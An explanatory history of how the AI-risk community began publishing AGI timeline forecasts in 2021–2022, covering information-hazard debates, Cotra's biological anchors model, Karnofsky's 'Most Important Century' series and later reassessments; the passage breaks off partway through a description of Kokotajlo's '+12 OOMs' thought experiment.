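# How the AI-risk community began to speak openly about near-term AGI, 2021–2022

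## Why people who expected AGI soon kept quiet about it, 2016–2020

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a human can. Since the early 2000s a small community of researchers, funders and writers has worked on the risk that such systems will escape human control and cause a catastrophe. By the late 2010s many of its members thought AGI might be a decade or two away, but many of them avoided saying so in public, or said so without giving their reasons. In 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, members began to publish forum posts, essays and transcripts with the predicted dates for AGI, arguments and odds of survival they had previously shared mostly in private.

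The community consisted of two overlapping groups, rationalists and effective altruists (EAs). Rationalists gathered on LessWrong, a discussion site Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 to teach better reasoning. EAs, who try to work out where money and careers do the most good, had the EA Forum. Yudkowsky had also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), then co-led by Holden Karnofsky, was the largest funder of AI-risk work. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran reasoning workshops and recruited for alignment research. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held conferences where members of the community met academics and staff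 of the companies trying to build AGI, chiefly OpenAI and Google's DeepMind.

A person's timeline is their probability distribution over the year in which AGI arrives. Someone who puts much of that probability within about 10 to 15 years has a short timeline, though usage varied and some people objected to the label. Open Philanthropy preferred to forecast transformative AI, which it defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A system might do that without matching humans at everything, so a forecast of transformative AI is not quite the same as a forecast of AGI.

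Someone writing about AGI can disclose a date (when AGI may come), the reasons for that date, an outlook (how likely AGI is to end in catastrophe) or a call to action (what others should do). They can disclose any of these without the others. For example, a person who thinks AGI is fifty years away may still expect it to kill everyone, while a person who expects it in ten years may think it will go well. The arguments for keeping quiet also apply much more strongly to some of these disclosures than to others.

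### The grounds for silence

Much of the vocabulary came from Bostrom's "Information Hazards" (2011), which defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information. The paper sorted these hazards partly by how the information spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, while an idea hazard can come from the general idea alone. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to an idea leads others to pursue it, even if the idea was already public. The paper also listed signalling hazards, where speaking reveals something damaging about the speaker, and disappointment hazards, where bad news hurts the person who hears it. On LessWrong, "infohazard" became the everyday word for all of these.

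Some people kept quiet because they feared that drawing attention to AGI would start a race, a risk known as an attention hazard. If respected people announced that AGI was near, companies and governments that had paid it little attention might start their own programmes, leaving safety researchers less time. A date alone is enough to create this hazard, even without an argument. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, gave a hostile summary of this reasoning in her essay "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019), drawing on conversations she had taken part in. She described it as the belief that others would soon build AGI without making it safe, so its proponents had to build it first, and had to discuss strategy in private so that others did not get the wrong ideas. She thought the reasoning rested on scary stories with little evidence behind them.

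The worry about revealing a path to AGI is narrower and closer to an idea hazard. Vaniver, who worked at MIRI and helped run LessWrong, explained it most clearly in a comment on Taylor's essay, written in a personal capacity. If you think timelines are short because technologies X and Y may fit together neatly, saying so in public makes it more likely that somebody combines them. Vaniver compared this to openly discussing whether nuclear weapons were possible at a time when some scientists had private grounds for an opinion.

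On its face, this argument counts only against publishing reasons, not dates. But Vaniver thought an organisation's strategy also reveals technical facts, and told a story about the Space Shuttle to illustrate this. The United States justified the shuttle by savings that were plainly not going to appear. Soviet planners assumed the Americans were being rational, inferred a secret use, and built a copy to be ready for it. If there had been such a use, they could probably have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they did not. By the same logic, if a well-informed organisation confidently gave an early date for AGI, its competitors would infer that there was something to look for.

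People also feared losing credibility if their forecast turned out to be false. Bostrom's definition doesn't cover this fear because it includes only true information. AI had been through several "winters", periods when funding collapsed after exaggerated promises. Another commenter on Taylor's essay wrote that most AI researchers expected long timelines, which seemed more scientific, while short timelines sounded like hype. The commenter added that people who remembered the winters worried about the field's funding, and listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks among the prominent researchers who had said publicly that AGI was far away.

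Yudkowsky offered a psychological explanation for this fear in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley filled a room with smoke while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned apathy responded 10% of the time. People look calm while they check whether others are alarmed, and the others are doing the same. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that there would never be such an alarm for AGI, and that people would go on mistaking their fear of embarrassment for uncertainty about the facts.

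Of the four reasons for keeping quiet, concern for readers' mental health has the least evidence behind it. People certainly had grounds for this concern. Qiaochu Yuan, a LessWrong writer, called timelines the decision-relevant question, because at some point they get short enough that saving for retirement is pointless and having children may be wrong. In CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*, a 2019 question-and-answer thread on LessWrong, a staff member called thinking about singularity scenarios "profoundly disorienting" and typically worse than losing a deeply held childhood religion. But the staff member was explaining why an institution should exist to help people through the experience, and nobody in that exchange gave the distress as a reason to keep timelines from them. It is hard to say how many people in these years kept quiet for that reason.

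### First-hand testimony

The fullest account of the silence comes from Ben Pace, who worked full-time on running LessWrong. In the thread where CFAR took questions on 20 and 21 December 2019, a user called riceissa asked briefly about timelines, and Pace added a long comment. He remembered "something of a hush" across the wider network of people working on existential risk, beginning around the time of FLI's second AI conference, at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. Since then he had met people who said in lowered voices that they were very worried but rarely explained why. He compared their manner to a remark by Sam Altman, the OpenAI co-founder, that anyone who shared his beliefs about the timeline and effects of AGI would find it hard to think about much else. Such a remark conveys alarm without giving a date or an argument.

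In Pace's experience, many well-informed people explicitly recommended not sharing information about timelines. He said he had Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, MIRI and FHI in mind, but not CFAR, because he could not recall ever discussing timelines with its people. He guessed that the companies were responsible for a good part of this silence. DeepMind, he wrote, had every visitor to its offices sign a non-disclosure agreement and required its employees to get permission for any blog post about AI.

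Pace was troubled by how people had then formed their beliefs. He described a herd that turns and runs because the animals in front are running, which economists call an information cascade. Following the leaders is often sensible, but these leaders would not say what they had seen when asked. Pace's examples were friendly ones. His colleague Raymond Arnold had written two years earlier that everybody's timelines should now be shorter and more explicit, but much of Arnold's own belief came from trusting someone closer to the work. Yuan took short timelines very seriously but had never worked one out with an explicit model. Pace found this strange in a community that had spent a decade publishing its reasoning about AGI. He doubted that the people keeping the secret had thought nearly as hard about the harms of secrecy as about its benefits, though he said he could not really tell because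 of the secrecy.

This is one man's recollection of the circles he moved in, written fast and revised several times. Some support for it comes from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI who took questions on the EA Forum in 2020. He remembered that a few years earlier the part of the EA community most concerned with the long-run future had felt that short timelines "were more likely than not". He recalled people seriously asking whether to encourage anyone to start a doctorate in machine learning, since it might be too late by the time they graduated. Garfinkel warned that his memory might be exaggerated and asked whether others shared it. Max Daniel replied that it mostly did not match his own experience. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, sided with Garfinkel and suggested that views might have differed between the San Francisco Bay Area and Europe. The private conviction that Pace saw from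 the outside was therefore real in some places and perhaps faint in others, roughly as one would expect of a belief that people passed on in conversation and did not write down.

In November 2018 MIRI's director, Nate Soares, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". The institute would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a specific benefit to safety. Soares feared that insights into alignment might also help people build more capable systems, and he wanted researchers to be able to think without first asking whether each thought was safe to share. The policy covered research results and did not forbid anyone from saying when they expected AGI. But the two were hard for outsiders to separate, because a forecast could rest partly on unpublished research. One critic summarised an unnamed AI organisation's position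 as being that AGI would probably come in the next 20 years, that many of its reasons for believing this were secret, and that they were secret because publishing them would bring AGI sooner. A reader guessed that the organisation was MIRI.

### Could one publish the number and keep the argument?

The discussion under "The AI Timelines Scam" is the most careful one from these years on whether the secrecy was justified. Taylor argued that pressures within the field, including the money and attention that bold claims bring, push beliefs towards short timelines, and that private discussion shields those beliefs from correction. Vaniver conceded that secrecy has some of this drawback, since someone who keeps an idea secret may never find out that other people have already tried to join X to Y and failed. But Vaniver replied that people can learn much of this through private discussion, and that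 it was not obvious that public discussion would do much better.

Another participant proposed a compromise. Publish your probability distribution, D. Then state that Z% of your grounds are object-level views which you will not share, and that the remaining (100 − Z)% are base rates and other considerations from the outside, which you will. This would protect the link between X and Y and still let other people see what you believe and how much of it they are being asked to take on trust. The participant listed what the lack of good public discussion was costing:

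- Safety researchers were more likely to be wrong about timelines, and so to do less relevant work.
- People across the field wasted effort re-deriving the same arguments and working out whom to trust.
- Common knowledge, which coordination depends on, was much harder to build.
- Outsiders, including other AI researchers, had less reason to take the field seriously.

The participant then weakened the case for secrecy by pointing out that the harm from disclosing an insight depends on the insight being correct. Predictions about how AI will reach human level are usually wrong, and safety researchers had no compelling advantage at making them, so the expected harm is smaller than it feels to the person keeping the secret. Vaniver mostly agreed. This argument doesn't address the fear of a race, since a mistaken announcement that AGI is near could start one just as well as a correct one.

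Vaniver also thought partial disclosure could mislead. If someone has five reasons for privacy and states only the three they can safely share, those three look like the full list. When asked why reasons for privacy should themselves be private, Vaniver gave the example of a student who hides some opinions because they hope to become a government policy analyst. Saying "I am hiding my views on X" already does some of the damage of revealing them. A third commenter described the same problem for an imaginary researcher, Alice, who can't share a dangerous idea or explain why it is dangerous, and whom outsiders will then suspect of lying for status. The reply was that Alice could explain the danger to Carol, whom both sides trust, and let Carol vouch for it. If Alice would not do even that, she should accept the damage to her reputation. That seems the stronger position when someone like Carol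 exists, but the people Pace described were mostly asking to be trusted without one.

Vaniver also pointed to a confusion that secrecy made worse. People said to "have short timelines" sometimes meant only that ten-year scenarios deserved planning. Someone can put most of their effort into preparing for an early arrival of AGI that they think unlikely, just as a 5% chance of Lyme disease is reason enough to act. Onlookers who saw the effort but not the person's probability estimates could easily conclude that the person expected AGI within the decade. Taylor later said she had been discouraged from writing about timelines, and her account became part of a wider quarrel in October 2021.

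### What people said in public anyway

The silence was far from complete. In May 2016, before the quiet period that Pace remembered, Karnofsky wrote on Open Philanthropy's website that he saw at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within the next 20 years. He helped direct the largest budget in the field, and he gave this estimate as one of his reasons for making AI risk a priority. The estimate was cautious, giving a lower bound on the probability but no median date, and Open Philanthropy had no detailed model to show in support of it until Ajeya Cotra shared her draft report in 2020.

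MIRI's 2017 strategy update was vaguer. It said that its researchers had no consensus, but that in aggregate they gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not arriving by, say, 2035. On average, they now thought arrival before 2035 moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. The individual estimates do not seem to have been published. Someone at MIRI later recalled that various people there had moved in 2016 and 2017 to medians between 2030 and 2040. This is compatible with the update but much more specific. A careful reader in 2017 could learn that MIRI's staff had moved toward earlier dates, but not how far or why.

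Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay, published in October of the same year, is hard to place because it urged people to start work on alignment now but gave no date for AGI. He argued at length that nobody can time AGI, and did not cite secrecy as a reason for leaving out a date. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky argued that the timing of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, so everyone else's sense of difficulty is poor evidence about it. He had once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them ventured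 answers. He also cited a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. Those asked about the full automation of all occupations gave it even odds in 121 years, while those asked a slightly differently worded question about all tasks answered 44 years. He concluded that confident predictions are rarely possible "beyond a one- or two-year horizon".

The argument applies to short timelines as much as long ones, and Yudkowsky accepted this. He thought most claims that AGI was far or near weren't based on any model. The argument fits a little awkwardly with the median timelines that people at his own institute reportedly held by then, but it doesn't contradict them, since a person can have a median and very little confidence in it. Still, someone who had read only the essay could not have told whether a MIRI researcher who gave no date had no estimate or was withholding one. The essay also hints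 at a preference for withholding information. When Yudkowsky mentions that the leading project might publish its theories before proving them, he adds "although I hope not". Yet in the same comment in which Pace complained about the secrecy, he credited Yudkowsky with trying harder than basically anyone else to explain how he thought about timelines.

### The overhang post, July 2020

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor and much more capable. The result supported the scaling hypothesis, the claim that making existing kinds of neural network larger, with more data and computation, is enough to reach very general abilities. This was a problem for anyone who worried about revealing a path to AGI, because a possible path had now been published.

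On 27 July Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, posted *Are We in an AI Overhang?* on LessWrong. He used "overhang" for a situation in which people have been able to build transformative AI for some time but haven't because nobody has realised it is possible. He feared that this was the present situation. He thought GPT-3 would trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, with "timelines measured in months". He gave reasons and a rough timeline, though the timeline was for the next large projects and not for AGI itself. The post was also a clear candidate for an attention hazard, because Jones was telling readers that a large prize might be within reach of whoever spent the money first. It spread beyond LessWrong to the technology sites Hacker News and Slashdot.

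LessWrong's moderators "curate" a small number of posts, which puts them in front of many more readers. One moderator curated Jones's post after considering whether it was an infohazard, and a user asked what had convinced him that it was not. He thought that if the world really was in an overhang, open conversation would on the margin improve the outcome by letting people coordinate. He also thought that many people in machine learning already held Jones's view, so keeping the post off the front page would hardly reduce their number, while a good written version might create common knowledge. The participant who wanted published distributions had made the same argument a year earlier but had not persuaded those withholding them.

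The moderator's other reasons applied only to this post. It discussed safety more than similar posts did, and he expected that whatever replaced it would not. Curation would mostly send it to people who already cared about safety, the people it was most important to inform. He still thought some arguments about timelines were too dangerous to promote, but he judged that this post had already reached so many readers elsewhere that his decision would make little difference to any harm it did.

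## Forecasts published by funders, from Cotra's draft report to Karnofsky's "Most Important Century"

Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the foundation's detailed model on 18 September 2020, less than two months after Jones's post. She linked to a Google Drive folder containing the report in a LessWrong post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), and asked readers for feedback. She had worked on the report since about May 2019, and it had then gone through an internal review. The report was 169 pages long, or more than 200 with its appendices.

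Cotra preferred that people not share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view" and it might well contain errors. She seems to have worried that a provisional chart would circulate without its caveats and that people would take it for the foundation's official position. That worry is closer to a fear of losing credibility than to a fear of starting an AI race, and neither of her stated reasons concerns an information hazard.

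Anyone who found the post could still read the whole argument, run the model, and see other people's guesses for its inputs through Elicit, a forecasting tool. A year earlier, a commenter under Taylor's essay had suggested publishing a probability distribution but withholding the sensitive part of the argument for it. Cotra instead gave a technical audience every step of the argument and asked them not to spread the summary.

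The report still spread, though slowly. In December 2020, a reader who had found it on LessWrong copied the post to the EA Forum with Ajeya Cotra's permission. In May 2021, she explained the model in an interview with the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), which was published only as a transcript because the recording had failed.

### How the biological anchors work

To forecast when transformative AI will arrive, Cotra asked in what year somebody would be able to afford the computation needed to train it. Researchers count computation in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced model when she published, had taken about 10²³ FLOPs to train.

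The first step was to estimate how many FLOPs a transformative model would need if people built it with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology, which she called anchors. A low anchor is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second, thirty years (about a billion seconds) comes to 10²⁴, only ten times the figure for GPT-3. A very high anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution up to humans, more than 90% of it in nematode worms. The anchors in between, which carried most of the weight, describe a neural network about as big as a brain. For these, roughly:

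training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of FLOPs the network uses per second of its own working time. H is its "effective horizon length", the number of such seconds it must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. N is the number of attempts it must learn from, which grows with the size of the network. Predicting the next word of a text has a horizon of about one second. If a model could learn to do science only by carrying out week-long projects, H would be about 600,000, and the compute needed would rise in proportion. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

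The second step was the price of computation. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOPs in 2020 and that this number would double about every two and a half years. At the 2020 price, a billion dollars bought 10²⁶ FLOPs, a thousand times what GPT-3 used. The third step was willingness to spend, meaning how much the largest project would pay for one training run. She extended the existing trend, in which spending was rising quickly from a low base.

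The fourth step allowed for algorithmic progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who had rebuilt six leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 model. The 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, since researchers cannot directly optimise a system that nobody has built. She warned that she had spent less time on this component than on any other.

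For each future year, Cotra's draft report multiplies spending by FLOPs per dollar to estimate how much computation somebody could afford for a training run. It compares this amount with a probability distribution over how much computation training a transformative model would require by then. The probability that the requirement is no more than the affordable amount is the chance that somebody could pay for the training by that year. Yudkowsky later attacked the whole method, and Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (December 2021) that the argument did not depend on people ending up using modern deep learning.

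Accounts of the result differ slightly. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Others put the median at 2053 or 2055. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives about 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, and adds that these were roughly her own views at the time, all things considered. She also said that she would have given meaningfully different numbers on another day or if the question had been framed differently. The differences between the accounts look like rounding and matter little. About 2050 is the best figure to quote because it is hers. All of these years are a little early as arrival dates, since the model estimates when someone could afford to train the system, not when someone will have built it.

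The report's structure probably mattered more to the quarrel about secrecy than its median did. One reader who thought Cotra had put the computation requirements much too high still wrote, in a review under *Draft report on AI timelines*, that it was the best thing anyone had written on the subject. He compared it to a proper climate model, and other methods to extending a line through past temperatures. Someone who expected a shortage of data to hold AI back, or who expected faster progress, could change the relevant number and see how the forecast changed. Pace had complained in 2019 that people were copying the beliefs of leaders who wouldn't explain themselves, and the report gave people an explanation they could examine piece by piece.

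### Karnofsky writes for outsiders

In 2021 Karnofsky brought the forecasts to a much wider audience. He started a blog, Cold Takes, in July, and published a series of posts there that summer and autumn called "The Most Important Century". He also released audio versions, a PDF and a summary of a few pages. Cotra had asked people not to circulate her conclusions in short form. Within a year Karnofsky, who was her boss, was doing so, though with far more explanation than a chart on Twitter could include.

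Before turning to AI, the series argues that the economy cannot keep growing at its current rate for much longer. At 2% a year, it would be about 10⁷⁰ times its present size in some 8,200 years, which is more than one of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. Karnofsky's guide to *Most Important Century* on Cold Takes concludes that people should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse rather than more of the same.

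In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky then described a technology that could cause the explosion. He called it PASTA, meaning AI systems that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He defined transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", which is looser than the foundation's usual comparison with the industrial revolution. If PASTA arrived this century, he thought, digital people or misaligned AI might soon exist. He thought this century could be the most important one because whichever came to dominate might then found very stable civilisations that filled the galaxy for billions of years.

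In *Where AI forecasting stands today*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He based these estimates on several technical reports, many of them from Open Philanthropy. These included Cotra's and two that the foundation had released earlier in 2021, on how often ambitious research goals succeed and on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth.

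Karnofsky expected readers to ask why experts were not saying this if it was right. He answered that no field of experts existed for the question. AI researchers know how to build AI systems, but that does not make them good at predicting when the systems will reach some distant level. There was therefore no expert consensus for his claims to contradict or rely on, and he thought the stakes were too high to wait for one to form. This is a fair reply to the charge of defying the experts, but it leaves the reader depending heavily on reports that the foundation produced to guide its own spending.

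The series says much less about the outlook. In a guest post, Cotra explains why advanced AI might be misaligned, with potentially catastrophic consequences. When Karnofsky introduced *The Most Important Century* on the EA Forum, he called it "very unclear" whether the transition he described would be good or bad. He ended the series with a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action, because he could not tell which actions would help and which would do harm. He advised readers who agreed with him to do whatever was robustly good now and otherwise get into a position to act well later.

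Karnofsky wrote because he thought the possibility got too little attention, discussion and investment, "particularly from people whose goal is to make the world better". He wanted to change that or else attract criticism that would change his mind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the EA movement, he said he felt that he and his colleagues were making really big decisions based on this belief. His worry that too few people took AGI seriously was the opposite of the worry behind the attention-hazard argument.

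In March 2022 Karnofsky made the same case by email to the influential economist Tyler Cowen, who published the message on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). Karnofsky wrote that it could be very bad news if "folks like you" went on thinking transformative AI a remote possibility until it had obviously arrived. He compared the moment to early January 2020 for COVID, when people did not know enough to be sure but knew enough to be highly alert.

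### How soon this was

Even odds by 2060 were startling to someone like Cowen but late to someone who had heard the lowered voices that Pace described. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 15 years only at above 10%, and his median was 39 years away. MIRI staff reportedly held medians 20 to 30 years earlier than his. Yudkowsky had given the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not totally seriously, as Astral Codex Ten notes.

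Karnofsky's figure for 2036 repeated the bound he had given in 2016, but by 2021 he had a published argument for it and a much larger readership. His series therefore ended a period in which the field's largest funder spent money on the basis of a forecast without showing how it had reached it. The series did not include the view of people who privately expected AGI within ten years, or give them a reason to drop it.

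### Two announcements in late 2022

By August 2022, Cotra put the probability of transformative AI at about 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. Her median was ten years earlier than it had been two years before, and her probability for 2036 had risen from 15% to 35%. She calculated that a rise of this size is the right response to evidence that is three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not.

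The change she ranked first concerned what counts as transformative. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, and scientific research in particular. Now she thought automating most of AI research might be enough. In her example, the field needs ten more years of work to produce an AI scientist, but AI systems that speed up that work tenfold would reduce the wait to one year. Such systems would also have less need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, so developers could train them on short tasks, where H in the formula is small and training takes much less compute.

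She listed several smaller reasons. Spending on research would probably rise as AI became profitable, and early systems might do some of the research themselves. Deep learning could have stalled after 2020 but hadn't, and scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated by nearly a factor of ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She said that further thought and conversations with people had changed her mind more than events had.

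Cotra acknowledged pressures that might have influenced her forecast. Admitting a large error would make people doubt her earlier judgment, which gave her a reason to revise her timelines too slowly. But most of her friends felt intuitively that timelines were short, and for many of them that belief justified their careers. For two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although almost everyone outside her circle would have called them too short.

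Readers thought Cotra's probabilities were unevenly spread over time. She had mentioned a 10% chance by 2026, which left only 5% for the next four years and 20% for the six after that. Cotra agreed that the 2026 figure looked a bit high. One commenter, whose own median was somewhat earlier than hers, thanked her for being so specific and said they lacked the knowledge, courage or "epistemic virtue" to do the same. So in August 2022 at least one person with shorter timelines was still reluctant to give a specific forecast, and did not mention information hazards as a reason.

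Cotra said the biggest effect of her shorter timeline on her own behaviour, and on that of many people whose views had moved the same way, would probably be to become "more forceful and less sheepish about expressing urgency" when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy. She told a commenter that it was also worth convincing outsiders that AI could really come soon and that it was not crazy to think so. This time nobody had to protect the graphics, and *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) announced the result on the EA Forum within hours. A reader there worried only that the title might leave people thinking they were safe until 2040.

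On 23 September 2022 a second funder, the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its forecasts about AGI. They were the baseline for its "AI Worldview Prize", which offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed the fund's forecasts. The fund estimated a 20% chance of AGI by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, it estimated a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of humanity's potential.

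The fund, which had hundreds of millions of dollars to spend, published numerical estimates of both when AGI would arrive and how it might turn out. It offered to pay outsiders to challenge those estimates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that publishing them is dangerous. Its timeline was also far from short, since Cotra's new median was three years earlier than the date by which the fund gave AGI a one-in-five chance of arriving. FTX went bankrupt in November, before the fund could award the prizes, and Open Philanthropy held a similar contest in 2023.

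### How the forecast has fared

Alexander returned to Cotra's report in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. AGI had still not arrived, he noted, but informed opinion by then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. He thought Cotra had been right about most of the reasoning behind that date. AI had improved mainly because companies spent more on computation. Cotra had come close on how fast their spending would grow and how fast the price of computation would fall, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres.

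Cotra's error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress, the component she had studied least. Algorithms improved by about 200% a year, while she had allowed for about 30%. By 2019 image recognition was an easy problem and most of the simple gains had been made, but researchers at the frontier of AI still had many to find. The computation available for training, adjusted for better algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra had expected. Over five years, that is growth of roughly 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into a successor to her model that Tom Davidson had published in 2023, and the median forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

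Alexander found that the stranger anchors matter very little because the highest and lowest cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the forecast. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, a reply on LessWrong in the same month, treats this as a poor defence. It gives the example of an economist whose forecast includes a 10% chance of the second coming and a 10% chance of friendly aliens. The two might cancel, but you would still doubt the rest of the forecast. This criticism of how Cotra chose the anchors seems right, but it does not explain the missing twenty years, which come mainly from a single growth rate.

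One commenter on that reply thought Cotra should have kept her number private because it carried so many caveats. In 2015 he had to estimate the 2025 market for carbon-fibre car parts, and found that reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart. He told his employers so and gave them a flowchart of possible futures instead of publishing an estimate. His argument for silence did not depend on publication being dangerous. But if Cotra had taken his advice, nobody outside Open Philanthropy could have pointed out that algorithmic progress was the weak part of her estimate, as the blogger Nostalgebraist did.

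### Did Open Philanthropy play down short timelines?

Yudkowsky later objected to the date in the 2050s. On 20 December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he asked the EA community to check his belief that Open Philanthropy, and EAs in general, had reached bad timelines and bad estimates of the danger by invalid reasoning. He wanted to do this before building a longer critique on that belief. He wrote that these views controlled the funding and "were explicitly publicly promoted at the expense of saner beliefs".

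The best evidence that people around the foundation concealed short timelines is an answer on LessWrong to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or regarded as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in but not that it was dangerous. The commenter thought this secrecy significantly affected what the foundation believed and signalled at the time.

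This is an unusually clear statement of the attention hazard, and it fits what Pace reported in 2019. But it is one person's memory, seven years later, of unnamed speakers who may not have been on the staff. If it is accurate, the speakers had reason to dislike Karnofsky's series, in which he told a large audience that AI might make this the most important century and left open whether that would be good or bad.

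Nothing similar has come to light about Cotra's report. She said in 2022 that its results had been close to her real views, and someone hiding a shorter timeline would be unlikely to publish a working model that others could use to derive one. The foundation's procedures explain some of the delay, since the report went through internal review and then appeared as a draft with a warning that it was not yet the institutional view. They can't explain much of the five years between Karnofsky's 2016 estimate and his public case for it, because the report didn't exist for most of that time. The foundation probably never had a single view to hide. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, a member of its staff, wrote that it has none. He added that his own view since 2010 had been a qualified version of "if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies", which gives no date.

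Yudkowsky allowed that the staff might have been sincere. His main charge was that they had not noticed they faced a hard problem in keeping their timelines free from the influence of funders and friends. A commenter on the LessWrong reply to Alexander made the same point about institutions, arguing that any bureaucracy can produce a 169-page report with graphs, and will somehow end up giving the job to someone who very sincerely reaches a conclusion that doesn't shock the bureaucracy.

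Alexander considered whether social pressure had swayed Cotra's forecast and came to think it less likely. He reasoned that Hernandez and Brown's study was almost the only evidence on algorithmic progress when she was writing, so she had little freedom to choose a convenient number, and that her other inputs were more or less right. A critic replied that her 2022 update shortened her timelines through several changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable person could have got an earlier date from the same model in 2020. The critic is right, but this shows only that she had room to be swayed. Cotra herself gave the only detailed account of social pressure, in 2022, and by then most of the pressure she described was towards shorter timelines.

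The charge that the foundation promoted its forecast "at the expense of saner beliefs" is the weakest of Yudkowsky's claims, at least as it applies to Cotra's report. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most persistent advocates of short timelines, started from her spreadsheet. He recalled in the 2025 discussion that he had changed each input to the value he thought correct and ended up with a median of about 2030. A sceptic objected that if the same method yields 2030 or 2050 depending on who uses it, the answer must come from the user's intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that, in his case, playing with the model had changed his intuitions.

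## Daniel Kokotajlo's short-timeline posts on LessWrong, 2021

When Kokotajlo put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet, he found that most of the gap between their forecasts came from her estimate of how much computation a transformative model would need. He turned that disagreement into a thought experiment in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which he posted on LessWrong in March. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so +12 OOMs means a trillion times as much compute. The post was part of an investigation into timelines for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on a very large scale.

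### What a trillion times more computation would buy

In the thought experiment, a Compute Fairy visits Earth in 2016 and makes every computer a trillion times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have the same ideas over the next five years as they had in reality, but OpenAI spends 10³⁵ FLOPs on GPT-3 instead of 10²³. Kokotajlo asked readers to set a timer for five minutes and think about what people could build. He then described five projects of his own:

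- OmegaStar is a version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, ten million times larger and so about the size of a human brain. It learns to play all 30,000 games in the Steam online store, and to predict text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7) is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters that learns from the world's text, audio and video. Programmers chain calls to it into "bureaucracies", in which some calls divide up a task, others do the parts and others combine the results. They then breed the bureaucracies that perform best.
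- Crystal Nights reruns evolution in a simulated world. Cotra thought this would take about 10⁴¹ FLOPs, so the programmers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature.
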